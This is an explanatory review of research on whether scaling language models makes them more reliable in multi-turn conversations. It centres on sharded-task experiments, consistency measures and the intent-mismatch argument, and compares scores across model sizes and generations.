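# Does scaling language models make them more reliable in multi-turn interaction?

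## What scaling, reliability and multi-turn interaction mean, and how to compare them

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers have improved these models largely by adding parameters and training them for longer. They have mostly measured the improvement with single-turn tests, in which the model receives one complete question and gives one reply. Larger and newer models do better on these tests.

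Much real use of language models is multi-turn. A user reads a reply, adds a missing detail and corrects a mistake, or a program lets the model take dozens of actions in a row, each depending on the last. We need experiments to find out whether the gains from single-turn tests carry over to these longer exchanges, and whether a model that succeeds at a task today would succeed at it again tomorrow. The answers depend a good deal on what counts as scaling and how one measures failure.

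### How a chat model carries on a conversation

A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who work with open models. It keeps no running memory of the exchange. Software turns the list of messages into one long sequence, with markers that show who wrote what, and for most models adds a marker at the end that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

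When the user writes again, the software adds the model's reply and the new message to the list and submits the whole list. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that every request carries the full conversation history. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so that the developer sends only the new message. This changes little besides where the transcript is stored, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input. The length of the transcript is also limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request.

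The model's own replies therefore become part of its input. A wrong guess in the second reply is still there when the model writes the sixth. Agents, which are models that act through software tools, also have their earlier actions in their input. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports that nearly all agent programs append each action word for word, followed by whatever the tool returned, even when the action failed. In tests of six models, this record made them more likely to repeat a failed action. The probability of that action, over a fixed set of four candidates, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The models were tiny by current standards (at most 1.7 billion parameters), so the size of the effect may not carry over to large ones.

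Statelessness also helps researchers. According to Anthropic's documentation, earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. An experimenter can therefore invent a conversation history, with or without errors, and measure how it affects the next reply.

### Four things that people call scaling

Strictly speaking, scaling means giving a model more parameters or training it with more compute (more arithmetic). People also use the word for moving to a newer generation of models, and for letting a model write out more reasoning before it answers. These change different things, so a result about one may not hold for another.

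Comparing models by **parameter count** comes closest to isolating the effect of size when the models belong to one family, a set that a single developer builds at several sizes with similar data and methods. Across families, the training data, tuning recipe and provider of the build vary along with parameter count. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of how compression damages small models, gives this as its reason for also comparing the smallest and largest members within each of six families. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also compares models within families, on tasks that run over many turns. It uses Alibaba's Qwen3 models at 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models at 4, 12 and 27 billion.

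Even within these ladders, models can differ in more than size. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, the 12-billion model on 12 trillion and the 4-billion model on 4 trillion. The largest therefore has nearly seven times as many parameters as the 4-billion model and was trained on three and a half times as much text. If training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, as the usual rule of thumb has it, the largest took about 24 times as much compute to train.

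Qwen3 has a different complication, which is that its models were not all trained the same way. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a four-stage process for the flagship models after their basic training. The smaller models went through distillation, which needs less compute and trains a small model to imitate a large one. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter model is a flagship, and those from 0.6 to 14 billion were distilled from the flagships. The largest of the four models that Sinha and colleagues use therefore differs from the other three in training as well as in size. A jump between 14 and 32 billion would be weaker evidence about size than a steady rise from 4 to 14 billion.

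A fair comparison across model sizes also needs the same test items for every model. Gumaan gave every model identical, pre-written errors. If he had let each model act and studied its own mistakes, the results would have mixed up the effect of size with the difficulty of the mistakes, because larger models make rarer and harder ones.

**Training compute** is harder to isolate because that requires two models of the same size, one trained for longer than the other, and the families above include no such pair. Compute figures are also mostly unavailable for models that are not open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists training compute among the subjects on which the entire industry is opaque.

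**A newer generation** of models differs from the last in nearly every respect. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, OpenAI could change the data, architecture and post-training, and make the model larger or smaller, and outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. Comparing generations therefore gives good evidence on whether the models people can buy are becoming more reliable, but very little on whether size is the reason.

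**Reasoning at answer time** is the easiest factor to vary alone. The same Qwen3 model can run in thinking mode, where it writes intermediate reasoning before its reply, or in non-thinking mode, so a researcher can change the reasoning while keeping size and training fixed. To turn reasoning off, the software inserts an empty reasoning block, and the model answers straight after it. Developers can also cap the number of reasoning tokens.

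Closed models, which the public can use but not download, can't be used to test the effect of size, because their developers mostly don't disclose it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic model information, a category that includes model size, though Google does give sizes for its open Gemma models. The name GPT-4o-mini suggests a smaller model than GPT-4o, but not how much smaller or what else differs between them. This limits the evidence, since many of the strongest models are closed.

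### Average accuracy and reliability

If two models both score 80% on a test of 100 tasks, one may be steady and the other erratic. The steady model always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, while the erratic model has an 80% chance of solving each task on each run. We cannot distinguish them from a single run. Over ten runs, the steady model solves 80 tasks all ten times, while the erratic model solves only about 11 tasks all ten times (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). If one success in ten runs is enough, the erratic model looks better, because it will solve practically all 100 tasks at least once.

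Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw the same contrast and explain why it matters in practice. If failures fall on a fixed set of tasks, engineers can find them, repair them or keep the model away from those tasks. If failures change from run to run, engineers can't isolate them in this way. One of their examples is an airline's service agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five. Results also vary widely between runs in real systems. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%.

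Researchers measure this in several ways, and the resulting numbers are not interchangeable. Rabanser and colleagues measure what they call outcome consistency. For each task they take the success rate *p* over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task that the model always or never solves counts 1, and one that it solves half the time counts 0. With enough runs, the steady model scores 1 and the erratic model 0.36. Since a model that fails every task would also score 1, the score means little without the model's accuracy.

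In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) run each task ten times and score each run from 0 to 100. They define a model's *aptitude* on a task as the 90th percentile of its scores, roughly its best runs, and its *unreliability* as the gap between that and the 10th percentile, roughly its worst. They then average both measures over tasks. Given many runs, the steady model has an aptitude of 80 and an unreliability of 0, while the erratic model has 100 for both. Unreliability is a rather coarse measure here, because on tasks with only right or wrong answers, any success rate between 10% and 90% produces the full gap of 100. Outcome consistency would still distinguish a model that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds half the time.

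Part of the variation comes from deliberate randomness. A model normally picks each token by a weighted draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, and outcomes still differed between runs. They point to rounding in the arithmetic and changing server load. In a conversation, such small differences can affect later turns, because each reply stays in the transcript and every later reply builds on it.

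Reliability would need no separate study if models always succeeded, since they would then be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but say that current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic agent tasks. As the example shows, a model with 80% accuracy could have almost any level of consistency.

### Three measures of what a conversation costs

Suppose we test a small and a large model on the same tasks twice, once with each task given in a single message and once with it spread over a conversation. The scores are invented but not unusual.

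| | Single-turn score | Multi-turn score | Points lost | Retained share | Multi-turn failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 70% |
| Large model | 90 | 60 | 30 | 67% | 40% |

How the large model compares with the small one depends on the measure. The large model loses more points when moving from single-turn to multi-turn interaction, but it retains a slightly larger share of its score (the multi-turn score divided by the single-turn score). It also fails far less often in conversation.

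Points lost is the right figure for someone who already has a model and is deciding whether to put the whole request into one message, because it gives the number of extra failures per hundred tasks. Retained share is better for comparing models with different single-turn scores, because it shows how much of each model's single-turn ability survives. The failure rate matters most to someone choosing a model, who has no reason to care whether a failure comes from the conversation or from lack of ability. In the table, conversation accounts for 30 of the large model's 40 failures per hundred tasks, but only 20 of the small model's 70. As models improve on single messages, conversation can account for a growing share of the remaining failures, even while the total falls.

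Real results split in the same way. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real patients' medical questions and follow-ups, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third, and GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 lost twice as many points and kept a smaller share of its score (78% against 86%), but it was still 8.8 points ahead. These models are from different generations and their sizes are not known. Each turn also brings a new question, so some of the drop may reflect harder follow-ups. A cleaner design gives models the same task in single-turn and multi-turn form. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which does this, Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points above a Gemma model in the single-turn form and about level with it in the multi-turn form.

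Points lost is a biased measure, because a model that starts at 50 cannot lose 60. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that ranking models by single-turn score did not reproduce their ranking by points lost, but cautioned that the losses may depend partly on each model's starting score. Multiple-choice tests make the bias worse. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), the larger models showed the steepest drops in one task, partly because the smaller ones were already close to random guessing and had little left to lose. Using retained share only partly fixes the problem. On four-option questions, a model that drops from 30% to 25% keeps 83% of its score, even though it now does no better than chance.

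Length alone can also lower success, even if a model's accuracy at each step stays the same. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the result, it will finish ten steps without error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would finish the hundred steps about 90% of the time. A small difference between two models on a single-turn test can therefore become very large over a long task. Sinha and colleagues, who build on this reasoning, stress that it assumes a constant error rate and no self-correction, and that real models satisfy neither assumption. It is still the baseline to check first. To show that long exchanges make a model worse, an experiment has to find a decline in accuracy on individual turns, because length alone can produce a low final score.

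These distinctions lead to three questions about any experiment on model size and conversation. Do larger models fail less often when the task runs over several turns? Does the gap between their single-turn and multi-turn performance shrink, and is it measured in points or as the share of single-turn performance retained? Are larger models' results more consistent when researchers repeat the same task?

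## The same task given at once or piece by piece

Researchers can measure how conversation affects a model's performance by giving it the same task all at once and piece by piece, then comparing the scores. Laban and Hayashi, with two colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce, did this on a large scale in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, first released in May 2025. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, named it an Outstanding Paper in April 2026. (Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation* (2026), calls it a Best Paper Award.) In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, the selection committee, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), praised the experimental design. They acknowledged concerns about the "dated models" but considered the conclusions still relevant to current ones.

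### Cutting a task into pieces

The method starts from existing test questions. One of them, from GSM8K, a set of elementary maths problems, is about Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and Hayashi split this problem into five short messages, called shards. The first gives the goal, which is to find how long it will be before Jay is ready for the fight. The others add the sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. If a model answers before it receives the message about melting, its answer will be three hours.

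A language model does most of the sharding. It splits each instruction into segments, and the researchers drop any instruction that yields fewer than three. The model then rewrites each segment as a casual message that makes sense by itself, so that every shard after the first can come in any order. To check for lost information, the researchers run the original instruction, the shards joined together, and the shards joined in shuffled order, ten times each. They keep the instruction only if both joined versions score at least 80% as well as the original. Two authors then review every instruction by hand.

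GPT-4o-mini simulates the user in the conversation. It receives the whole instruction, picks the shard that best fits the exchange so far, and rewords it, revealing at most one shard per turn. For example, if the model under test outputs a question about how fast Jay works, the simulated user can reply with the rate. The model under test gets no warning that the request is incomplete.

GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer, and extracts any answer for scoring. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the shards run out, and the model is scored on its best answer. This scoring favours the multi-turn setting, since a single-turn test allows only one attempt. The authors read a sample of the conversations and judged about 98% of them valid.

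The main experiment compares three settings:

- **FULL** gives the original instruction in one message.
- **SHARDED** reveals it over several turns.
- **CONCAT** puts all the shards into one message as a bulleted list, which shows whether the rewording alone does any harm.

The six tasks are writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths word problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. On the first four, a run scores 100 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Captions are scored on their overlap with reference captions (BLEU), and a language model grades the summaries. Fifteen models were run ten times on each of about 600 instructions in each of three settings, which produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost roughly $5,000. No task needed more than 20,000 tokens, so the experiment does not test very long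 transcripts.

### How much of its score each model keeps

The average loss from FULL to SHARDED was 39%. Nearly every model scored lower in SHARDED on every task (Cohere's Command A did marginally better on table captions). CONCAT scores averaged about 95% of FULL, so the rewording explains little of the loss. That figure was bound to be fairly high because the researchers had already removed instructions that did badly in joined form, but it still confirms that the shards together contain what a model needs. The three weakest models scored only 86% to 92% of FULL in CONCAT, which suggests that harmless rewording affects small models more.

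Three pairs of models allow a rough comparison by size. The averages below are simple means of the published scores on the six tasks, and the retained shares come from Laban and Hayashi.

| | Single-turn average | Multi-turn average | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67 | 42 | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66 | 38 | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 45 | 57.9% |
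| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 48 | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 | 47 | 64.5% |

Llama 70B does far better in conversation than Llama 8B, and GPT-4o does somewhat better than GPT-4o-mini. But all of them lose a similar fraction of their score when the task is given piece by piece, and within each pair the fractions differ by less than two percentage points. The larger models do better in conversation mostly because they also do better when given the whole task at once.

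However, the averaging method understates the difference. Each published share is the average of six ratios, one per task, so a task on which a model scores close to zero counts as much as any other. Llama 8B scored 13.7 on table captions in a single turn and 13.3 in conversation. Keeping 97% of this very poor score raises its average.

On the four pass/fail tasks alone, Llama 8B kept 58% and Llama 70B kept 63%. GPT-4o-mini kept 58% and GPT-4o kept 64%. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, with 61% for Flash and 56% for Pro. Larger models may keep slightly more, but the differences are small and one of the three pairs contradicts this.

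In conversation, Llama 8B failed on these four tasks 67% of the time and Llama 70B failed 45% of the time. GPT-4o-mini failed 50% of the time and GPT-4o 41%. Gemini Pro failed more often than Gemini Flash, 47% compared with 43%, even though Pro failed less often in a single turn.

Much of Pro's trouble came from calling software tools, where its score fell from 97.8 when the task was given at once to 36.3 when it was given piece by piece. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 95.4 to 33.3 on the same task. Llama 8B, generally a much weaker model, scored 45.5 when the task was given piece by piece, higher than both. A model's single-turn score is evidently a poor guide to how well it will do on a particular task in conversation.

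The Llama pair is the most useful of the three because we know that one model has almost nine times as many parameters as the other. But the two come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

### What ten runs can and cannot measure

To separate ability from consistency, Laban and Hayashi compute three numbers for each instruction from its scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ over *n* = 10 runs:

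- average performance: *P* = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ) / *n*
- aptitude: *A* = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability: *U* = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

When models received a task piece by piece (SHARDED) instead of all at once (FULL), their aptitude fell by 16% and their unreliability rose by 112%. "LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" concludes that models lose little of their ability in conversation and mainly become less consistent.

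In single-turn tests, more capable models were more consistent. Llama 8B had an unreliability of 49, against 14 for Llama 70B and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In conversation the differences were much smaller, with 56 for Llama 8B, 47 for Llama 70B and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were about equal in both settings (20 and 22 in a single turn, 49 and 48 in conversation). Taken at face value, larger models are more consistent on single messages but hardly more so in conversation.

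The measure has a problem, though. A percentile of ten runs often falls between two of them, so the result depends on the rule for interpolating between runs, which the paper does not specify. Under linear interpolation, a common default in statistical software, a pass/fail task has an unreliability of 0 with ten passes, 10 with nine passes, and 100 with anywhere from eight down to two.

As a result, unreliability can rise simply because the average falls. Suppose a model has the same chance of success on every task and each run is independent. Its expected unreliability is about 30 if that chance is 90%, and about 96 if it is 60%.

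A ceiling effect also limits how unreliable a high-scoring model can appear. A pass/fail task can only count 100 towards unreliability if the model fails it in at least two runs out of ten, which lowers the task's average score by at least 20 points. A model that averages 97 on such tasks can therefore have an unreliability of at most 15. The strongest models scored close to that average on several single-turn tasks, but none did in conversation. The ceiling effect therefore accounts for some of their steadiness in single-turn tests and some of the loss of that steadiness in conversation.

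Aptitude has the opposite weakness, because two passes in ten are enough for a full 100. If a model's chance of success fell from 90% to 40% on every task, its expected aptitude would only drop from about 100 to 96. When the success rate falls fairly evenly across tasks, these formulas therefore tend to produce a small loss of aptitude and a large rise in unreliability.

The measures are still informative, however. If a model stopped solving a third of its tasks altogether and kept solving the others every time, aptitude would fall and unreliability would stay at zero. Laban and Hayashi work through such a case, and their data look different. Many tasks that models always solved in a single message became tasks that they sometimes solve. This finding matters to anyone who wants the same result twice, but the figures don't establish that conversation makes models erratic in addition to making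 them worse.

In conversation, the larger models scored clearly better than the small one in both their bad runs and their good runs. The 10th percentile averaged 3 for Llama 8B, 18 for Llama 70B and 24 for GPT-4.1, while the 90th averaged 59, 65 and 71. The difference between the two percentiles doesn't show most of this improvement, so it helps to look at them separately when comparing sizes.

### Where the conversations go wrong

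Laban and Hayashi also searched their transcripts for causes and blame four behaviours. These are patterns in existing conversations, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between settings.

In one transcript, Llama 8B answers too early. The simulated user asks for the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries before saying what he baked. The model invents four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and starts adding up their calories. When the user then mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, the model adds these to its invented list. It correctly works out 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but its final answer is 45,000 instead of 85,000.

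On the Python and maths tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9, while those that waited until the final fifth averaged 64.4. For GPT-4o the figures were 36.0 and 90.4, and the second is about as good as its single-turn scores on those tasks. Waiting may not explain the whole gap, since some instructions may both invite a late answer and be easier. But the gap is large, and it is obvious why waiting would help, because a model that answers early has to guess whatever the user has not yet said.

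When new information arrives, models tend to patch their last answer instead of starting again, and their answers grow. Their final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than single-turn answers to the same instructions. Even correct answers were longer in conversation than in a single turn, averaging 850 characters versus 668 for Python programs and 129 versus 113 for database queries.

**Models neglect the middle turns.** The summary task shows which turns a model draws on, because each turn brings new documents and the summary must cite its sources. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. The effect was typically milder in stronger models, and this is the only behaviour reported to differ by capability.

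Models scored lower on average in conversations where their replies were longer. When each model's ten conversations on the same instruction were ranked by average reply length, the shortest fifth scored 40.7 on average and the longest fifth 35.6. The gap was larger for Python (55.3 against 42.5), but on software tools the shortest replies did worst. Because the ranking compares runs of the same model on the same instruction, the gap can't be due to wordy models being worse overall. The comparison doesn't show whether long replies cause the confusion or whether a model that is already confused writes more.

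The two reasoning models in the experiment did not do noticeably better than average, even though such models can work out what information is missing before they reply. OpenAI's o3 retained 64.1% of its single-turn score and DeepSeek-R1 retained 60.8%, against an average of 61% for all fifteen models. Their replies were about a third longer than those of the other models, and Laban and Hayashi suspect that the longer replies contained more assumptions.

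This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. Neither model was tested with its reasoning turned off, so the effect of reasoning can't be separated from the other differences between o3 and GPT-4o. The results show only that the reasoning in these two models was not enough to solve the problem.

### Fewer pieces, less randomness and more reminders

Few people would split a short maths problem into as many as five shards. To see whether the size of the shards matters, Laban and Hayashi took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged the shards into seven, six and so on down to one. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on every version.

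Splitting a task across two messages instead of giving it in one raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49. The paper concludes that how finely a user splits the request makes no major difference. That fits GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability rose from 32 with one message to 45 with two, then stayed between 53 and 65 with more. It fits GPT-4o less well, since its unreliability kept rising and reached 71 with eight messages. The safest reading is that the first split raises unreliability the most and that further splits can raise it more.

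The same experiment shows why comparing model sizes by unreliability is risky. With eight shards, GPT-4o had an unreliability of 71 and GPT-4o-mini had 56, which makes the larger model look less dependable. Yet GPT-4o scored higher at both the 10th percentile (19 against 13) and the 90th (90 against 69). The gap between its two percentiles was larger only because its good runs were so much better.

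If unreliability starts with random word choice, lowering the temperature should reduce it. In single-turn tests on 40 instructions with 20 runs each, setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 and GPT-4o-mini's from 16.0 to 6.8. In conversation, with the simulated user's temperature left at 1, GPT-4o's unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's did not improve (from 49.8 to 51.0).

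Setting the simulated user's temperature to zero as well left both models at about 30. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to small differences that remain even at zero temperature and build up from turn to turn.

For GPT-4o-mini, the drop in unreliability from 51.0 to 30.5 came entirely from making the simulated user less random. Ten single-turn runs all start from the same prompt, but in SHARDED runs the user may choose different shards or phrase them differently. So part of what is counted as the model's unreliability in the main experiment is variation in what the user told it. Real users vary too, so this variation belongs in an estimate of how a product will behave, but it is less desirable in a comparison of how consistent two models are.

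Two further settings test whether software around the model could fix the problem by repeating what the user has said. In RECAP, the conversation runs as usual, then a final message tells the model its earlier solutions were wrong, lists everything the user has said, and asks it to try again. In SNOWBALL, every new message repeats all the earlier ones. The scores are averages over the four pass/fail tasks.

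| | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

RECAP recovered about half of the performance lost in the conversation, and SNOWBALL recovered about a third for GPT-4o-mini and a fifth for GPT-4o. RECAP is less realistic, because software cannot identify the user's last message in advance.

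In both RECAP and CONCAT, the model receives a single message with all the information it needs, but in RECAP that message comes after a conversation full of the model's own attempts. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in RECAP than in CONCAT, even though it had more chances to get the answer right. Since the RECAP message supplied any missing information, most of the remaining loss must come from the earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower, so the larger model was only slightly less affected.

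Warning GPT-4o in advance that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask about them, raised its average only from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score rose seven points on Python but fell six on software tools.

In a smaller test, the two models translated ten German sentences into English, receiving two sentences per turn. Neither did worse than when it received all ten at once. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 in a single turn and 42.1 in conversation, and GPT-4o scored 35.9 and 40.9. Each new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translations valid, so the model never has to revise what it has written. Splitting a task across turns is evidently harmless when its parts are independent. Laban and Hayashi expect losses when an answer has to be generated, depends on several requirements, and may need to change as a whole when a new requirement is added.

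### Models from GPT-5 onward

All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, but Laban and his team repeated the test on newer models in early 2026. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10% to 20%. Provenance Brief's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026), a news digest's entry on that article from 28 February, mentions GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6.

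The real improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest. The Decoder describes the new test as comparing SHARDED with CONCAT, whereas the original 39% loss compares SHARDED with FULL. Against CONCAT, the original loss was roughly 36%. If the retest did use CONCAT as its baseline, the improvement is about three points rather than six.

The retest compares model generations, so it cannot show whether size made the difference. Targeted training could explain the gains on Python better than general capability would, since developers have put great effort into coding assistants, which people use over many turns. Microsoft's project page gives only the original results, with no breakdown of the retest by model.

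Other groups also found losses in newer models. *TurnWise* (2026) compares each model's replies in conversation with its own single-turn ability, and GPT-5 Chat still did worse in conversation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) ran the sharded tasks five times per item and found that a newer reasoning model, DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking, still lost performance. It attributes the losses to ambiguity in the users' messages.

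The most recent of these tests, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026), applies sharding to questions that require combining several facts. Models generally did worse when a question came in pieces, both when they answered from memory and with every method tested for looking up documents. The one exception was a set of three-step questions on which one configuration did better in conversation than in a single turn. Looking up documents adds another difficulty, because a question in pieces can lead the search software to different documents than the full question would.

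### How far the simulated user resembles a real one

The user in these experiments is unusually cooperative. It states its goal in the first message, then adds true and relevant information until it has supplied everything. It never changes its mind, misunderstands a term, asks for something impossible or gives up. Laban and Hayashi therefore think real losses are probably larger than those they measured. According to The Decoder, Laban made the same point about the retest and expected steeper drops with users who change their minds halfway.

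That is plausible, but the bias could also be in the opposite direction, because the simulated user rarely objects. When Llama 8B invented a raspberry mille-feuille, the user went on to the next fact about cinnamon rolls, while most people would have told the model to stop making things up. The simulated user occasionally made such corrections, but its instructions did not encourage them. A real user who corrects a wrong assumption early might prevent much of the later damage. Only an experiment with real people on the same tasks could show which effect is larger.

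The questions in *ThReadMed-QA* come from real patients, and all the models did worse after the first question. Claude Haiku's score fell the most, from 72.3 to 47.3 by the third question. But the patients were asking follow-up questions, not completing an earlier request.

How much this problem affects daily use also depends on how often people leave things out. Laban and Hayashi cite an experiment in which annotators had a complete instruction in front of them to convey through a chat window. They passed on all of it only 34% of the time.

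## Whether missing information explains the failures

When a request leaves something out, no model can be sure of the right answer, however large it is. If most failures in conversation come from such gaps, adding parameters will not fix them, and developers should work on getting the missing information from users. Geng Liu and colleagues make this case in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, released in February 2026. They claim to show on theoretical grounds that size and better training alone cannot fix these failures, which is a stronger claim than that larger models have not fixed them so far.

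### The argument that size cannot help

Liu and colleagues split success into two parts. The model has to infer what the user wants, and then it has to carry that out. With *C* for the conversation so far, *I* for the user's intent and *R* for the reply, they write

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*)

where the sum runs over every intent the user might have. *P*(*R* | *I*) stands for execution and *P*(*I* | *C*) for inference. Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks it has understood, understands the user 60% of the time, and always fails when it has misunderstood. It succeeds 54% of the time. Perfect execution would raise that only to 60%.

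Models do well on these tasks when they get them in a single message, so Liu and colleagues assume that execution is stable and attribute the loss to inference. They express the difficulty of inference as *H*(*I* | *C*), the conditional entropy of the intent, or the uncertainty that remains after reading the conversation. This is two bits when four intents are equally likely and zero when only one is possible. They argue that the uncertainty stays high whatever the model's size, because people say as little as they can and users with different intents often write the same words. The model then falls back on the intent its training data make most likely, that of an average user, and a larger model only gets better at guessing what that average user wants.

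Training rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones, so Liu and colleagues regard an early, provisional answer based on a plausible guess as a rational strategy and not simply a mistake.

A standard identity from information theory helps to separate what size can change from what it cannot. If a model assigns probabilities *Q* to the possible intents, and *P* are the best probabilities anyone could assign after reading the same conversation, then the model's average error in predicting the intent (its log loss) is

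*H*(*I* | *C*) + *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*)

The entropy *H* depends only on users and what they write, so no reader can reduce it. The divergence *D* measures how far the model falls short of the best possible reader, and a better model can reduce it, in principle to zero. Liu and colleagues are right that scaling cannot reduce the entropy. But their conclusion follows only if entropy causes most of the failures, and only experiments can show whether it does.

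### A newer model that did worse

Liu and colleagues reran the four pass/fail tasks from the sharding test, with five runs per item. They put the pieces of each task into a logical order, because they thought a random order made some tasks incoherent. They also tested a "mediator", a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one clear request.

Their consistency score is one minus the gap between the best and worst of the five runs. On pass/fail tasks, this equals the share of tasks on which the five runs all pass or all fail.

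| | Score, single message | Score, in pieces | Score, in pieces with mediator | Runs agree, in pieces | Runs agree, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 54.2 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 46.8 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 69.9 |

The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's single-message average. Its four task scores (83.2, 96.3, 90.2 and 94.5) actually average 91.1, the figure used here.

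GPT-5.2 scored lower overall than GPT-4o-mini, a much older and cheaper model. It did worse on Python, database queries and software tools, and better only on maths (69.6 against 64.9). Its results also varied more between runs. Consistency scores tend to fall as average scores move towards 50%, but these two models' averages are too close for that to explain the difference in consistency.

Other tests of recent models conflict with Liu's result. GPT-5.2 kept only 47% of its single-message score on Python in Liu's test, but Python was the task that had improved most in the retest by Laban's team. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 14 points across six tasks, while the older GPT-4o lost 19. Liu's result shows that a newer model can do worse in conversation, but it doesn't establish a trend.

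DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking lost 34 points despite its reasoning. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning does not help when the premises are missing.

Liu et al. also reanalyse the original results of Laban and Hayashi and report a nearly constant degradation of about 60% across models of every size. This appears to misread the table, whose last column gives the share of its score that each model retained, not the share it lost. The misreading alone would not undermine their argument, since a constant retained share implies a constant loss. But the retained share is not very constant, ranging from 50.5% to 66.1% in the original table. In Liu et al.'s own runs, GPT-5.2 retained 53% and DeepSeek retained 64%.

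### The information was in the transcript

By the last turn of a sharded conversation, the simulated user has revealed every piece, and the CONCAT results of Laban and Hayashi show that the pieces are enough to solve the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* confirms this for its own questions, on which the largest model in each family kept 94.3% of its score when it received the pieces in one message. Uncertainty about the user's intent is therefore high in the early turns and close to zero at the end. The snowball problem can't be solved until the user mentions the melting, but the model gets another attempt after that.

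The differences between models also suggest that missing information does not explain most of the failures. On the Python tasks, DeepSeek solved 78.4% in conversation and GPT-5.2 solved 39.4%, although both received the same pieces of information. Those pieces must therefore have been sufficient for at least three quarters of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 83.2% of the tasks when it received each one whole, so a lack of programming ability does not explain most of its failures in conversation either.

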